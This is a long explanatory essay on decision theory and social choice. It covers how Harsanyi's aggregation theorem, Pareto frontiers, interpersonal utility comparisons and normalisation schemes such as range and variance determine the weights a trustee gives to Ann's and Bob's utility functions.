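B is the best choice for a whole range of weights because the frontier has a corner there. Armstrong (2011), in *In the Pareto-optimised crowd, be sure to know your place*, explains that where the frontier is a smooth curve, only one ratio of weights fits each point. Sometimes one of those weights is zero. Suppose the frontier were a quarter of a circle with a radius of 10, running from (10, 0) to (0, 10). At (10, 0), Ann's utility is as high as it can be. Moving along the circle to a point where Bob has 1 would lower her utility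 by only about 0.05, and with smaller moves she would lose even less for each unit Bob gained. If Bob's weight were above zero, however small, some such move would raise the sum. So (10, 0) is the best choice only if Bob's weight is exactly zero, even though it isn't wasteful.

The weights also don't have to be fair. In the discussion of Armstrong's post, a commenter imagined three players who divide a jackpot by majority vote. Any two of them can split 100 between themselves, or all three can share 105 equally. If two players split the 100 equally, they get 50 each and the third gets nothing, whereas the three-way split gives each player 35. The two-player deal isn't wasteful, because any alternative is worse for one of the two. It maximises the weighted sum with weights of 49, 49 and 2, which reflect who had the votes. With equal weights, the three-way split would have the higher sum, 105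 rather than 100.

*A fungibility theorem* points out that much the same proof yields two better-known results. One is the complete class theorem in statistics. Roughly, if no other decision rule does at least as well as a given rule in every state of the world and better in some, then the given rule is the best one for some assignment of probabilities to the states. States and probabilities replace parties and weights, as with the rain and dry weather in De Meyer and Mongin's version of Harsanyi's theorem. The other is the second welfare theorem in economics. Under suitable conditions, a competitive market can produce any allocation of goods that isn't wasteful, if people start with the right holdings. In this theorem, the slope of the separating line gives the market prices.

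Harsanyi's theorem starts from a complete ranking of lotteries and shows that some set of weights fits all of it. Because the argument here starts from a single policy, it assumes less about the chooser, but it also proves less, since its weights need only fit that policy.

### Wasting the right things

The argument works only if the chooser wants to raise the expected value of each function. A commenter on Nisan's post described a case where doing so leads to a bad choice. Suppose someone values food and water because she needs both to survive. She can have 1,000 units of food, 1,000 units of water, or 100 units of each. Tossing a coin to choose between the two 1,000-unit offers gives her an expected 500 units of each, so taking 100 of each looks wasteful. But with 100 of each she lives for about a hundred days, whereas after the coin toss she dies of hunger or thirst in about a day.

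The reply was that food and water are not values of the kind the theorem needs. If she had 3 units of water and no food, she would prefer 3 units of food for certain to an even chance of 7 or none, although the gamble has the higher expected amount. The commenter then changed the example so that the number of days she survives equals the amount of food times the amount of water. If she has 3 units of water for certain, she now does want as much expected food as possible, but she should still take 100 of each over the coin toss. But the theorem requires her to want more expected food whenever the options give the same expected amount of water, even if the actual amount of water varies with the amount of food.

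Ann's and Bob's functions come from their own choices between lotteries, so each of them wants a higher expected value. The condition is harder to meet when the functions represent one person's different values. Nisan lists one's own life satisfaction, everyone's total welfare and their average welfare as possible values, and a person may well care about how two of these combine. In that case, the list has to be changed before the argument can apply.

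Avoiding waste may also matter less than avoiding extremes. Another commenter compared three options for someone with ten values. The first option scores 100 on one value and 0 on the other nine. The second scores 99.99 on that value and 50 on each of the others, and the third scores 99.98 and 45. Only the third is wasteful, since the second beats it on every value, but most people would much rather have the third than the first. A method that sometimes wastes a little may therefore be better than one that never does but tends to choose extremes. The example doesn't count against weighted sums in general, because the second option wins easily with equal weights.

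### Flat stretches

The frontier between B and C is a straight line. At w = 55/6, every point on that line has the same weighted sum, and at any other w, the best choice is at one end of the line or somewhere else. So no weight makes a particular lottery between B and C the only best choice, although none of these lotteries is wasteful.

This matters most when the whole frontier is flat. A commenter on *Harsanyi's Social Aggregation Theorem and what it means for CEV* described two agents. One has a utility of 1 if 90% of the universe becomes paperclips and 0 otherwise, and the other has the same utility function for staples. If they fight for control, each has a 30% chance of winning. If they build a merged agent instead, they can split a full 100% chance between them. An even lottery between paperclips and staples would give each agent an expected utility of 0.5 instead of 0.3.

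But a merged agent that maximises a weighted sum has no reason to hold the lottery. If the paperclip weight is slightly larger, it makes paperclips for certain, and the staple agent would have done better to fight. If the weights are equal, every lottery has the same sum, including those that give one side no chance. To leave neither side worse off, the merged agent would have to prefer the even lottery to both certain outcomes, which violates independence.

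With equal weights, the merged agent can get round this by following the tie-breaking rule "when several options have the same sum, take the most equal one", which leads it to hold the lottery. Peitler (2023), in *Rational Bargaining*, accepts a coin toss on these terms, as a secondary principle that applies only when the main ones leave a tie. But the tie has to be exact. In Ann and Bob's case, a trustee with w = 55/6 might break ties in favour of an even lottery between B and C. If B were worth 46 to Bob instead of 45, B would have a higher weighted sum than C, and the trustee would no longer hold the lottery.

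The parties can also toss a coin before they fix the weights. On heads they build a machine that maximizes only paperclips, and on tails one that maximizes only staples. Each agent has an expected utility of 0.5, and either machine satisfies all the axioms. The same method reaches every point on any flat stretch with endpoints, because each such point is a lottery between the endpoints. A trustee who wants a 10/11 chance of B and a 1/11 chance of C can draw lots between w = 10, which leads to B, and w = 5, which leads to C.

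The commenter who raised the problem thought this worked but was unsatisfying. The two agents have to choose the lottery themselves, and the machine they end up with doesn't share their joint preference for it, since it maximizes either paperclips alone or staples alone. If the agents can carry out their joint preference only by drawing lots for a utility function, no single utility function expresses that preference. Whether they are right to want the lottery is a question about fairness, but if they do want it, a weighted sum can't fully describe what they want.

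Flat stretches can also lead to extreme choices that people don't expect. Nisan argues, with some caveats, that a small donor should give everything to the single best charity. Her gift is too small to change how much good the next pound would do at either of two charities, so all the ways of dividing it between them lie on a straight line. Unless her weights produce an exact tie, the best choice is at one end of the line, where one charity gets everything.

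### When the trustee can't randomise

Convexity came from randomising. Without it, some options that aren't wasteful don't maximise any weighted sum. Suppose that the trustee must choose one of these three outcomes and can't use lotteries:

| Outcome | Ann | Bob | Weighted sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 0 | 10w |
| E | 4 | 50 | 4w + 50 |
| C | 0 | 100 | 100 |

E isn't wasteful, because A is worse for Bob and C is worse for Ann. But E has a higher sum than C only if w is above 12.5, and a higher sum than A only if w is below 8.33, so no weight makes E the best. Ignoring one party doesn't help either, since that leads to A or C. On the plot, E lies below the straight line from A to C, so any line through E leaves A or C on the far side.

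A trustee who can randomise has no use for E. A 45% chance of A and a 55% chance of C gives Ann an expected utility of 4.5 and Bob 55, which is better for both than E. How much this argument proves therefore depends on whether the trustee can use lotteries. Harsanyi's theorem doesn't have this limitation, because it concerns the trustee's preferences between lotteries, including lotteries he can't hold. If those preferences satisfy the theorem's premises, he will never choose E.

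Peitler turns this into a test for rules of choice, called "no benefit of randomization". An outcome that a rule selects when lotteries are unavailable must still rank among the best under that rule when lotteries are available. Any rule that maximizes expected utility passes, because a lottery can't be better than the best outcome in it. The rule W, which multiplies the parties' expected utilities, fails. Without lotteries it selects E, whose product is 200, but with them it ranks an even lottery between A and C higher, at 250.

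### Different menus, different weights

Wei Dai, commenting on *A fungibility theorem*, objected that the weights may depend on the menu, the set of available options. A rule can avoid waste on every menu and still need different weights for each. He was thinking of the bargaining solutions of Nash and of Kalai and Smorodinsky, but W has the same problem. A trustee who maximises W never wastes anything here. The table shows what he chooses from three menus when he can use lotteries.

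| Menu | Choice under W | Ann | Bob | Weight w that fits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C, D | 10/11 chance of B, 1/11 chance of C | 5.45 | 50 | 9.17 |
| A, C | even chance of A or C | 5 | 50 | 10 |
| C, D | even chance of C or D | 3 | 50 | 16.67 |

Each choice lies in the middle of a flat stretch, so exactly one weight fits it. Because the three weights differ, no single weighted sum can account for all three choices.

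Nisan replied that a trustee who plans ahead makes only one choice. If the trustee assigns a probability to each menu before he knows which one he will face (a prior), he can choose a single policy that covers all of them. The argument about the frontier then applies to that policy.

Suppose the menu is equally likely to be A and C or C and D. If the trustee waits for the menu and then applies W, Ann gets an average of 4 (from 5 and 3) and Bob gets 50. If he plans to take A from the first menu and C from the second, Ann gets an average of 5 and Bob still gets 50. Deciding menu by menu is therefore wasteful, even though neither decision is wasteful on its own. Giving Ann one more unit takes 10 from Bob on one menu and 16.67 on the other, so the trustee should favour her where Bob loses less. Any weight between 10 and 16.67, used for both menus, leads to this plan. Applying W once to whole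 policies does too, because the plan's product is 250, against 200 for deciding menu by menu.

In a 2010 post, Armstrong gave similar advice to two people who don't yet know what they will bargain over. As Armstrong restates it, they should agree in advance on a number θ and maximise U1 + θU2 in whatever game they play, with an extra rule for ties. *Negotiable Reinforcement Learning for Pareto Optimal Sequential Decision-Making* (2018) gives the general result for a machine that acts for several people. If they share a prior about what each policy would lead to, a policy that isn't wasteful maximises a weighted sum of their utilities with fixed weights.

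Wei Dai was not satisfied, because the weights now depend on the prior instead of the menu. If the chance of the menu of A and C rises from 50% to 90%, the policy that maximises W fits only a weight of 10. If the chance falls to 10%, it fits only a weight of 16.67. The rule "plan ahead and maximise W" still doesn't correspond to a single weighted sum.

The trustee also has to stick to the plan. Suppose he learns that the menu is A and C. The plan gives Ann 10 and Bob nothing, so Bob will want to go back to an even chance of A or C. If the menu is C and D instead, the plan gives Ann nothing, and she will want to go back to an even chance of C or D. Neither switch would be wasteful by the trustee's new beliefs, because either Ann or Bob would gain and the other would lose. But if he would switch on either menu, he is back to deciding menu by menu, which was wasteful by his earlier beliefs.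 Nisan added a note to the post conceding that it isn't clear which beliefs the chooser should use. Fixed weights follow only for someone who can commit to a policy in advance and has a reason to judge it by the beliefs held at that time.

Using different weights for different pairs of people is wasteful for the same reason as using different weights for different menus. Suppose that Ann, Bob and a third person, Dan, make decisions in pairs. Ann and Bob treat a unit for one as worth a unit for the other, and so do Bob and Dan. Dan and Ann, however, treat one unit for Ann as worth two for Dan. The three of them can then all gain by adjusting their decisions slightly:

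| Decision | Ann | Bob | Dan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann and Dan | −0.01 | | +0.02 |
| Dan and Bob | | +0.016 | −0.016 |
| Bob and Ann | +0.013 | −0.013 | |
| Total | +0.003 | +0.003 | +0.004 |

Armstrong compares the weights to exchange rates between pounds, dollars and euros. If the separate decisions don't affect one another and each frontier is smooth, the combined result avoids waste only if the rates from pounds to dollars, dollars to euros and euros back to pounds multiply to 1. All three people's utilities then have a common scale. At a corner of a frontier, rates that don't multiply to 1 may still avoid waste, but other rates that do multiply to 1 would lead to the same decisions.

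Wei Dai also doubted that weights found this way are useful to the person who finds them. A trustee could work out the whole frontier, apply W to pick a lottery, read the weight off the slope at that point, and build a machine to maximise the resulting sum. The machine would then repeat a calculation he had already done, when he could simply have held the lottery. With all four outcomes available, it may not even choose the lottery he picked, because at w = 55/6 it is indifferent between B, C and every lottery between them. Nisan came to agree that someone whose policy maximises a function doesn't need to calculate with that function when deciding. A weighted sum saves the trustee work only if he can find the weights without first working out which lottery to pick.

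## How many free parameters remain, and can the functions themselves fix them?

By Harsanyi's theorem, a merged function that meets the premises is a weighted sum of the n parties' functions plus a constant. The constant never affects a choice, and neither does multiplying all the weights by the same positive number. So only the ratios between the weights matter, and n weights have n − 1 independent ratios. For Ann and Bob, the only free parameter is Ann's weight w when Bob's is set to 1.

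A single judgement by the trustee would settle that ratio. For example, if he is indifferent between A and C, then 10w = 100 and w is 10. Unanimity can't determine w, because every positive w satisfies Strong Pareto.

### Weights that make no difference

Sometimes fewer than n − 1 ratios matter. Suppose Carol, the third party who cares about both Ann and Bob, now has the function U3 = U1 + U2/10. The following weights all produce the same merged function, 10U1 + U2:

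| Ann's weight | Bob's weight | Carol's weight |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 0 |
| 5 | 0.5 | 5 |
| 0 | 0 | 10 |
| 20 | 2 | −10 |

Each row gives A and C a value of 100, B 105 and D 60, so the question of how much Carol counts has no answer. Three weights have two independent ratios, but the trustee's choices depend on only one combination, (w1 + w3) / (w2 + w3/10).

In general, k − 1 ratios matter, where k is the number of functions left after removing, one at a time, any function that is a weighted sum of the others plus a constant, until none is left. The number of outcomes also sets a limit. A function on four outcomes has four values, and choosing a zero and a unit fixes two of them, so the merged function has at most two free numbers, however many people the trustee acts for.

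D'Aspremont and Mongin point out that the weights are unique under Independent Prospects, the condition that each party has a pair of lotteries that matters to that party alone. Moving from D to A matters only to Ann and raises the merged utility by 4w1, so if the increase is 40, her weight must be 10. Moving from D to B gives Bob's weight in the same way. Once Carol is added, none of the three has a pair that matters to them alone, because whenever any two are indifferent between two lotteries, the third is too.

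Uniqueness helps only someone who already has a merged function and wants to calculate its weights, so a trustee still looking for one has to get the ratios of the weights from somewhere else.

### Importance and units

Equal weights don't settle the choice, even if neither Ann nor Bob matters more than the other. They select C, B or A depending on Ann's units, as the trustee found when he added the raw numbers. Any positive ratio of weights can be turned into equal weights by choosing suitable units. For example, a trustee who wants w to be 10 can replace U1 with 10U1, and then both weights are 1. Mongin rejects this way of turning a weighted sum into a plain one because it relies on a rescaling that none of the theorem's axioms mentions.

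The difficulty is that a weight combines two things: how much the party matters, and how large the party's unit is on some common scale. Three trustees could all use a weight of 10 for Ann and 1 for Bob, for different reasons:

| Size of Ann's unit, compared with Bob's | Ann's importance, compared with Bob's | Ann's weight |
|---|---|---|
| the same | 10 times as great | 10 |
| 10 times as large | the same | 10 |
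| 20 times as large | half as great | 10 |

These trustees would make the same choice from every menu, because only the product of the two factors affects what they choose. So nobody could tell from their choices which trustee favours Ann.

Requiring the rule to be impartial doesn't separate the factors either. D'Aspremont and Mongin derive equal weights from Anonymity, the condition that swapping the parties' utilities doesn't change how good an option is. For example, an option that gives Ann 10 and Bob 0 must be as good as one that gives Ann 0 and Bob 10. But this is impartial only if 10 units are as large a gain for Ann as for Bob. Otherwise, it favours whoever has the smaller units.

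The same problem arises when the functions are rival guesses about one person. Suppose the trustee acts for a single beneficiary who can't be reached, and he thinks there is a 5/6 chance that her utility function is U1 and a 1/6 chance that it is U2. If he uses these probabilities as weights, the ratio is 5 to 1 and he selects C. If he then writes U1 in units half as large, which doubles its values, the ratio becomes 10 to 1 and he selects B. The probabilities take the place of importance, but he still needs to know how much is at stake for her under U1 relative to U2.

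### Why fixed weights can't merge preferences

A rule for merging preferences should give one answer for each set of preferences. A fixed list of weights can't do that if two or more are positive. When two parties with positive weights disagree about a pair of options and everyone else is indifferent, multiplying one party's function by a large enough number reverses the ranking without changing anyone's preferences. If only one weight is positive and the rest are zero, rescaling that party's function leaves the ranking unchanged, but that party decides everything.

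A rule that uses only preferences must therefore cancel out the units. In effect, it divides each function by some measure s of the function's scale, where s grows in proportion to the units:

s(aU + b) = a × s(U), for any positive a

Each person's utility function U can be divided by a measure of its scale, s(U), before the functions are merged. If Ann replaces U with aU + b, where a > 0, her scale is also multiplied by a, so her rescaled function changes only by a constant and the merged preferences stay the same. The utility gap between her best and worst outcomes is one such measure, but there are many others, and they lead to different weights. Fleurbaey and Mongin (2018) mention forms of utilitarianism whose weights obey a normalisation of this sort and depend on more than people's names. They cite work by Edi Karni and by Amrita Dhillon and Jean-François Mertens.

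The functions can thus supply the missing ratios once somebody has chosen a measure of scale. Ann's and Bob's preferences don't determine that choice.

### What different comparisons allow

Economists have worked out which rules are possible when some features of the utility numbers are meaningful and others are arbitrary. They use Amartya Sen's framework, in which a rule takes one utility function for each party and returns a ranking of the options. Blackorby and Bossert (2004), in *Interpersonal comparisons of well-being*, explain that each assumption about what is arbitrary corresponds to a set of changes to the numbers that must leave the ranking the same.

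The theorems share three premises. The rule must return a complete and transitive ranking for every possible list of functions. It must satisfy Pareto indifference. It must also satisfy independence of irrelevant alternatives (different from the independence axiom for lotteries), which requires the ranking of two options to depend only on the parties' utilities for those two.

If there are at least three options, these premises imply that the rule uses nothing but utilities. Suppose that x and y have the same utilities for everyone under one list of functions as x′ and y′ have under another. We can write a third list that gives x and x′ the same utilities as each other, and likewise y and y′. By independence of irrelevant alternatives, x and y have the same ranking under the third list as under the first. By Pareto indifference, x′ and y′ share that ranking. By independence again, they keep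 it under the second list. So a single ranking of utility vectors, such as (10, 0) for A and (0, 100) for C, covers every pair of options. Which ranking this can be depends on what is arbitrary:

| What is meaningful | Changes that must not affect the ranking | What is left |
|---|---|---|
| no comparisons between parties | a separate multiplier and constant for each party | dictatorship |
| comparable units, but not zeros | one multiplier for everyone, a separate constant for each party | weighted sum |
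| each party's zero, but not comparable units | a separate multiplier for each party, no constants | weighted product |

All the multipliers are positive, and each result also needs a Pareto condition.

#### No comparisons

Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that a rule that uses only each party's ranking of the options must be a dictatorship. According to Blackorby and Bossert, Sen showed in 1970 that using utility functions in which the sizes of the gaps between options are also meaningful doesn't help if utilities can't be compared between parties.

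The proof is short for two parties. Suppose the rule ranks C above A, so that (0, 100) is better than (10, 0). Take any other two options about which Ann and Bob disagree. By choosing a zero and a unit for each person, we can restate the utilities so that the option Ann prefers becomes (10, 0) and the option Bob prefers becomes (0, 100). The rule must then rank Bob's preferred option higher again. Since Strong Pareto settles the cases in which they don't disagree, Bob always gets what he wants. If the rule ranks A above C instead, the same argument shows that Ann always gets what she wants.

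A tie also leads to a contradiction. If (10, 0) were exactly as good as (0, 100), then (20, 50) would also be exactly as good as (0, 100), by the same restatement. (20, 50) and (10, 0) would then be equally good, although Ann and Bob both prefer (20, 50).

The rule still fails when the options include lotteries. Mongin proves the same result for this case, provided every party maximises expected utility and there are at least three outcomes. Hamze Bajgiran and Owhadi (2021), in *Aggregation of Models, Choices, Beliefs, and Preferences*, credit similar claims to Ehud Kalai and Schmeidler (1977) and to Hylland (1980).

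Independence of irrelevant alternatives causes the problem here, because it requires the ranking of two options to depend only on people's utilities for those two. The only available measure of Ann's scale is then the gap between her two utilities. Dividing her utility difference by that gap leaves +1 or −1, which is just a vote for one option. The strength of her preference can be measured only by comparison with other outcomes or lotteries, which the condition excludes. A rule that divides by the gap between her best and worst outcomes avoids the theorem's conclusion by violating this condition. The weight of her preference between B and C then depends on how much she likes A. For a trustee who knows only preferences and won't accept a dictator, independence seems the most reasonable premise to give up.

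#### Comparable units

In 1977 Claude d'Aspremont and Louis Gevers showed that comparable units lead to a weighted sum even without lotteries. The proof, as Mongin presents it, resembles the argument about the Pareto frontier. Each party's zero is arbitrary, so comparing (10, 0) with (0, 100) is the same as comparing the change (10, −100) with no change. We then only need to find out which changes are acceptable, meaning at least as good as no change.

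Any fraction of an acceptable change is acceptable, because taking a fraction multiplies everyone's gains and losses by the same factor. Two acceptable changes made in succession are also acceptable together. So the acceptable changes form a convex set, and the changes for the worse form another. A straight line separates the two sets, its slope gives the ratio of the weights, and Strong Pareto prevents either weight from being negative.

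This doesn't settle ties. A rule that follows Ann's preference whenever she has one, and Bob's whenever she doesn't, satisfies all the premises. It gives Ann a weight of 1 and Bob a weight of 0, but uses Bob's preferences to break ties. Adding a continuity condition excludes this rule and makes every weight positive, while adding Anonymity also excludes it and makes the weights equal.

Mongin also shows that, given the shared premises, a trustee who satisfies the independence axiom for lotteries must treat units as comparable. Suppose we mix both A and C with a 50% chance of D. Their utilities change from (10, 0) and (0, 100) to (8, 0) and (3, 50), which is the same as halving everyone's numbers and adding 3 to Ann's. The ranking must stay the same under independence because we mixed both options with D in the same way, and under comparable units because we rescaled everyone's numbers by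 the same factor. The two conditions are equivalent, so Harsanyi's theorem and d'Aspremont and Gevers's have largely the same content.

Some critics conclude that Harsanyi assumed the interpersonal comparisons he claimed to derive. The philosopher John Broome traces the assumption to completeness, since a trustee who can rank A against C must already be able to weigh Ann's loss against Bob's gain. Broome doesn't think this makes the argument circular, because the premise requires only that some comparison be possible, and the theorem establishes which kind. Mongin accepts that defence but doubts that the assumption comes from any single premise. Even an incomplete ranking can involve comparisons between people, for example when it ranks some of the options they disagree about.

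Harsanyi denied that the theorem needed such comparisons, and Jacob Nebel defends him in *Aggregation Without Interpersonal Comparisons of Well-Being* (2022). Nebel treats the weights as dimensional constants instead of pure numbers, so they behave like prices per unit. Apples at £3 per kilogram cost the same as apples at £0.003 per gram. If we multiply Ann's utilities by 100, her weight changes from 10 to 0.1 and the merged preferences stay the same. This explains how a weight can be fixed although its numerical value changes with the units, but not why Ann's weight should be 10 on the original scale.

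#### Meaningful zeros

Suppose now that each party's zero means something, such as what the party gets if there is no agreement, and that all utilities are above it. Units are still not comparable. Taking logarithms reduces this to a problem much like the previous one, because multiplying Ann's utilities by 100 adds the same constant to all her logarithms. As before, we only need to know which changes, this time in the logarithms, are acceptable, and two acceptable changes are acceptable together. Half of an acceptable change must be acceptable too, because if half were for the worse, making it twice would be for the worse. Continuity extends this from halves to all fractions. The ranking therefore follows a weighted sum of logarithms, which is the same as ranking by

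U1^w1 × U2^w2

With equal exponents, this is the ranking behind Nash's bargaining solution. There are still n − 1 free ratios, but here they measure only importance. If Ann's utilities become a hundred times larger, every option's score is multiplied by 100^w1, where w1 is her exponent, so the ranking stays the same. Equal exponents therefore mean the same thing in any units, and Anonymity can justify them without a comparison of units.

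This has two drawbacks for the trustee. Preferences between lotteries don't provide a meaningful zero, so he needs one from elsewhere. And if he multiplies expected utilities, he violates the independence axiom, as the rule W did.

If the trustee can make more comparisons, he can use more rules. For instance, if he can tell which party is worse off, he can rank options by that party's utility alone, a rule that Blackorby and Bossert call maximin.

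#### An objection to the shared method

Nebel (2023), in *Ethics without numbers*, challenges the assumption that the ranking must stay the same when the numbers change in these ways. If everyone's utilities double, the reason may be that the units are half as large, or that everyone is twice as well off. Only the first is a mere change of notation, but the condition requires the same ranking in both cases. Nebel replaces the numbers with amounts of well-being, which distinguishes the two cases, and argues that a theory may reasonably treat them differently. He still thinks a theory that satisfies the condition is preferable, other things being equal.

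This objection is serious if the functions measure well-being, but it matters less to a trustee who knows only people's preferences. Multiplying all of Ann's numbers by 100 doesn't change any choice she would make, so for him it is only a change of units.

### Should the weights depend on the functions?

Sen objected to Harsanyi's theorem because its weights may vary with the functions being added, and in 1986 he asked for a derivation of utilitarianism with weights that don't. Under Harsanyi's premises, the trustee could lower Ann's weight from 10 to 2 if she changed her mind about B.

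Mongin's version, which covers every possible set of functions, provides such a derivation. As already argued, the rule amounts to a single ranking of utility vectors. Mongin shows that this ranking satisfies the axioms of expected utility, so a function G represents it, and G gives a mixture of two vectors the same mixture of their values. Only weighted sums plus a constant have this property. Since there is one G, there is one list of weights, up to a common factor.

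The weights are unique even when some sets of functions include a party like Carol, whose function is U1 + U2/10. While she has that function, weights of 10, 1 and 0 give the same result as weights of 0, 0 and 10. But if she came to care only about getting D, a trustee using 10, 1 and 0 would ignore her, and one using 0, 0 and 10 would always choose D. A rule that covers both cases therefore has to specify her weight.

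This answers Sen only if the utility numbers contain more than preferences. D'Aspremont and Mongin show this with a version in which everyone's preferences stay fixed and only the numbers vary. The weights are again the same for every set of numbers, so the merged ranking still depends on the units. If the rule must depend on preferences alone, fixed weights lead to dictatorship. Sen's demand therefore makes sense for functions already on a common scale. Without a common scale, the weights have to vary with the functions, at least enough to cancel their units.

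### Consistency across groups

A trustee may also have to act for different groups drawn from the same people. Three people form three pairs, each with its own ratio of weights, and the group of all three has two more ratios, for a total of five. Hamze Bajgiran and Owhadi connect these ratios with a condition called extended Pareto, which Lloyd Shapley and Martin Shubik introduced in 1982. If two groups with no members in common both find L at least as good as M, the combined group must too. If either group strictly prefers L, the combined group must also strictly prefer it.

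Suppose everyone prefers some lottery A to some lottery B, and scale each person's utility function so that the gap between A and B is 1. Hamze Bajgiran and Owhadi prove that if the scaled functions don't all lie on one line, each person has a single positive weight that applies in every group. These weights are unique up to a common factor, which reduces the five ratios to two.

This follows from the geometry of a triangle with the three people's functions at its corners. By extended Pareto, each pair's merged function lies on the side between their two functions. The function for all three must lie on the line from each pair's point to the opposite corner, so the three lines must meet at one point. By Ceva's theorem, they do so exactly when the three ratios, taken in order around the triangle, multiply to 1. Armstrong's exchange rates had to satisfy the same condition to avoid waste.

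If the three functions lie on a line instead of forming a triangle, the result can fail. In Hamze Bajgiran and Owhadi's counterexample, three people's functions are at 0, 1/2 and 1 on a line. The merged function is at 1/4 for the pair at 0 and 1/2, and at 3/4 for the pair at 1/2 and 1, so each pair gives its members equal weight. If the result held, the merged function for the pair at 0 and 1 would be at 1/2, but it is at 3/8, which means weights of 5 and 3. The whole group's function is at 7/16, so every merged function still lies between the functions of the groups that combine to form it, and extended Pareto holds.

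Hamze Bajgiran and Owhadi also let people's preferences vary. They find that, with at least four people, a person's weight may depend on who she is and on her own preferences, but not on what anyone else wants or on who else is in the group. Their result avoids dictatorship because it doesn't require independence of irrelevant alternatives, and because it covers only cases where everyone agrees about the two lotteries used for scaling.

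If the rule must also treat people alike, a person's weight can depend only on her preferences, and two people with the same preferences get the same weight. Extended Pareto doesn't determine how the weight depends on them. A trustee could give every scaled function a weight of 1, which makes the gap between the two agreed lotteries count equally for everyone. He could instead divide each function by the gap between that person's best and worst outcomes, or set the weight by any other positive function of her preferences.

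## Can each function be put on a standard scale?

A normalisation is a rule for choosing the scale s(U) by which to divide each party's utility function U. Dividing Ann's function by s(U1) and Bob's by s(U2) and adding the results gives the same ranking as w × U1 + U2, where

w = s(U2) / s(U1)

Researchers have proposed several measures of scale, and the trustee's choice depends on which one he uses:

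| Measure of scale | Ann | Bob | w | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| range (best minus worst) | 10 | 100 | 10 | B |
| standard deviation | 3.57 | 41.1 | 11.5 | A |
| best minus average | 4.5 | 63.75 | 14.2 | A |
| sum of all values, with the worst at 0 | 22 | 145 | 6.6 | C |
| range over the Pareto frontier only | 10 | 100 | 10 | B |
| best minus what a random dictator would bring | 5 | 50 | 10 | B |

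The standard deviation and the average treat the four outcomes as equally likely. As before, C has the highest sum when w is below 9.17, A when it is above 11.25, and B in between.

### The gap between best and worst

The simplest normalisation sets each party's worst outcome at 0 and best at 1:

(U − worst) / (best − worst)

B's sum is then 0.6 + 0.45 = 1.05, compared with 1 for A, 1 for C and 0.6 for D. Economists call this rule relative utilitarianism.

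*Justifications of Welfare Guarantees under Normalized Utilities* (Aziz 2019) collects the reasons computer scientists give for normalising. One is fairness, since giving each voter the same amount of utility to spread over the options is like giving each voter one vote. Another is that we may care more about the fraction of her maximum possible utility a person gets than about the amount.

The comparison with voting also fits scales other than the range, though. Much of the work that Aziz describes makes each person's utilities add up to 1, which is an even more literal way to give everyone one vote. For Ann and Bob, this method chooses C, because Ann has to divide her vote among A, B and D, while Bob puts more than two-thirds of his on C. A person who would be content with many outcomes therefore has less influence over each of them.

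Aziz also gives a reason for normalising that doesn't require anyone to accept the scale as fair. If an outcome reaches a fraction α of the highest normalised sum, no available outcome would dominate it (be at least as good for everyone and better for someone) if everyone got only α times their utility from that other outcome. D reaches 0.6/1.05, or 57%, of the highest sum, so no outcome would dominate D if Ann and Bob got only 57% of their utilities from that outcome. This guarantee holds even if Ann or Bob changes units, as long as the worst outcome stays at 0.

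### Spread and averages

The range depends on only two of a party's values. *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons*, by Owen Cotton-Barratt, William MacAskill and Toby Ord, proposes a measure that uses all the values. It is meant for comparing utilities between people, and for comparing what is at stake under rival moral theories when someone is unsure which theory is right. A chapter of *Moral Uncertainty* (2020), a book by MacAskill, Krister Bykvist and Ord, draws heavily on the paper.

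They propose giving every function the same variance, which is the average squared distance of its values from their mean. To do this, the trustee divides each function by its standard deviation, the square root of its variance. Ann's values differ from their mean of 5.5 by 4.5, 0.5, −5.5 and 0.5. The squares of these differences average 12.75, so her standard deviation is 3.57.

Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord argue that equal variance is the most plausible way to give every person or theory an "equal say". One way to understand this is through correlation, which is 1 when two functions express the same preferences and −1 when they express opposite ones. If two functions have the same variance, their sum is equally correlated with both. For Ann and Bob, equal variance gives the merged function a correlation of 0.23 with each. Scaling by range, where w is 10, gives it a correlation of 0.50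 with Bob's function and −0.07 with Ann's, and so favours Bob by this standard. With three or more parties, the correlations can differ even when the variances are equal, because some parties agree with one another more than others do.

Giving Ann and Bob an equal say in this sense doesn't produce a compromise, because the trustee who equalises variance chooses A, which is Ann's best outcome and one of Bob's two worst.

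Calculating the variance also requires a probability for each outcome. If the trustee treats all outcomes as equally likely, the result depends on how he lists them. Suppose A could happen on a Monday or a Tuesday, and neither Ann nor Bob cares which. If the trustee lists these as separate outcomes, w falls from 11.5 to 10.8 and he chooses B.

The LessWrong post *intertheoretic utility comparison examples* describes a normalisation that uses the gap between a function's average and its best value. This gap is what a party gains by choosing the outcome herself instead of having it drawn at random. A group choosing one dish to share from a menu of ten can show how this measure differs from the others. Eve loves one dish, Finn is allergic to one, and each is indifferent among the other nine. For each person, the table shows the difference in utility between that one dish and the rest after the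 trustee has rescaled the functions.

| Measure of scale | Eve | Finn |
|---|---|---|
| range | 1 | 1 |
| standard deviation | 3.3 | 3.3 |
| best minus average | 1.1 | 10 |

If we scale each person's utility function so that the gap from average to best is the same, Finn's allergy counts nine times as much as Eve's favourite. One argument for this weighting is that satisfying Finn rules out one dish, while satisfying Eve rules out nine.

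But if the trustee measures the gap from the average down to the worst outcome, w is 36.25/5.5, or about 6.6, and he chooses C instead of A. (Making each person's utilities add up to 1 gives the same weight, because with the worst outcome at 0, the sum of four values is four times their average.) On that scale Eve would count nine times as much as Finn. A trustee who wants to protect people from bad outcomes would therefore choose a different scale from one who wants to give them good outcomes, and the utility functions give no reason to prefer either scale.

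### Outcomes that nobody would choose

A trustee with positive weights never chooses the dominated outcome D, but removing it can still change his choice among the others. Adding an outcome F that gives Ann −10 and Bob 40 can also change his choice, although F is worse than B for both.

| Measure of scale | A, B, C, D | Without D | With F added |
|---|---|---|---|
| range | 10: B | 10: B | 5: C |
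| standard deviation | 11.5: A | 9.95: B | 5.3: C |
| best minus average | 14.2: A | 11.07: B | 8.3: C |
| sum of all values | 6.6: C | 9.06: C | 3.0: C |
| range over the frontier | 10: B | 10: B | 10: B |
| random dictator | 10: B | 10: B | 10: B |

Each entry gives w and the trustee's choice.

F doubles Ann's range, so it halves her weight. The more she dreads F, the less her preferences among the other outcomes count. Here the trustee switches from B to C, which Ann likes least of the original four. Kenneth Arrow objected to this kind of sensitivity in 1951 and called the 0-to-1 rule "extremely unsatisfactory".

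Variance is less fragile if the trustee can treat F as less likely than the other outcomes. If he gives F a probability of 1% and splits the rest equally among the others, w is 10.6 instead of 5.3, but he then has to justify the 1%.

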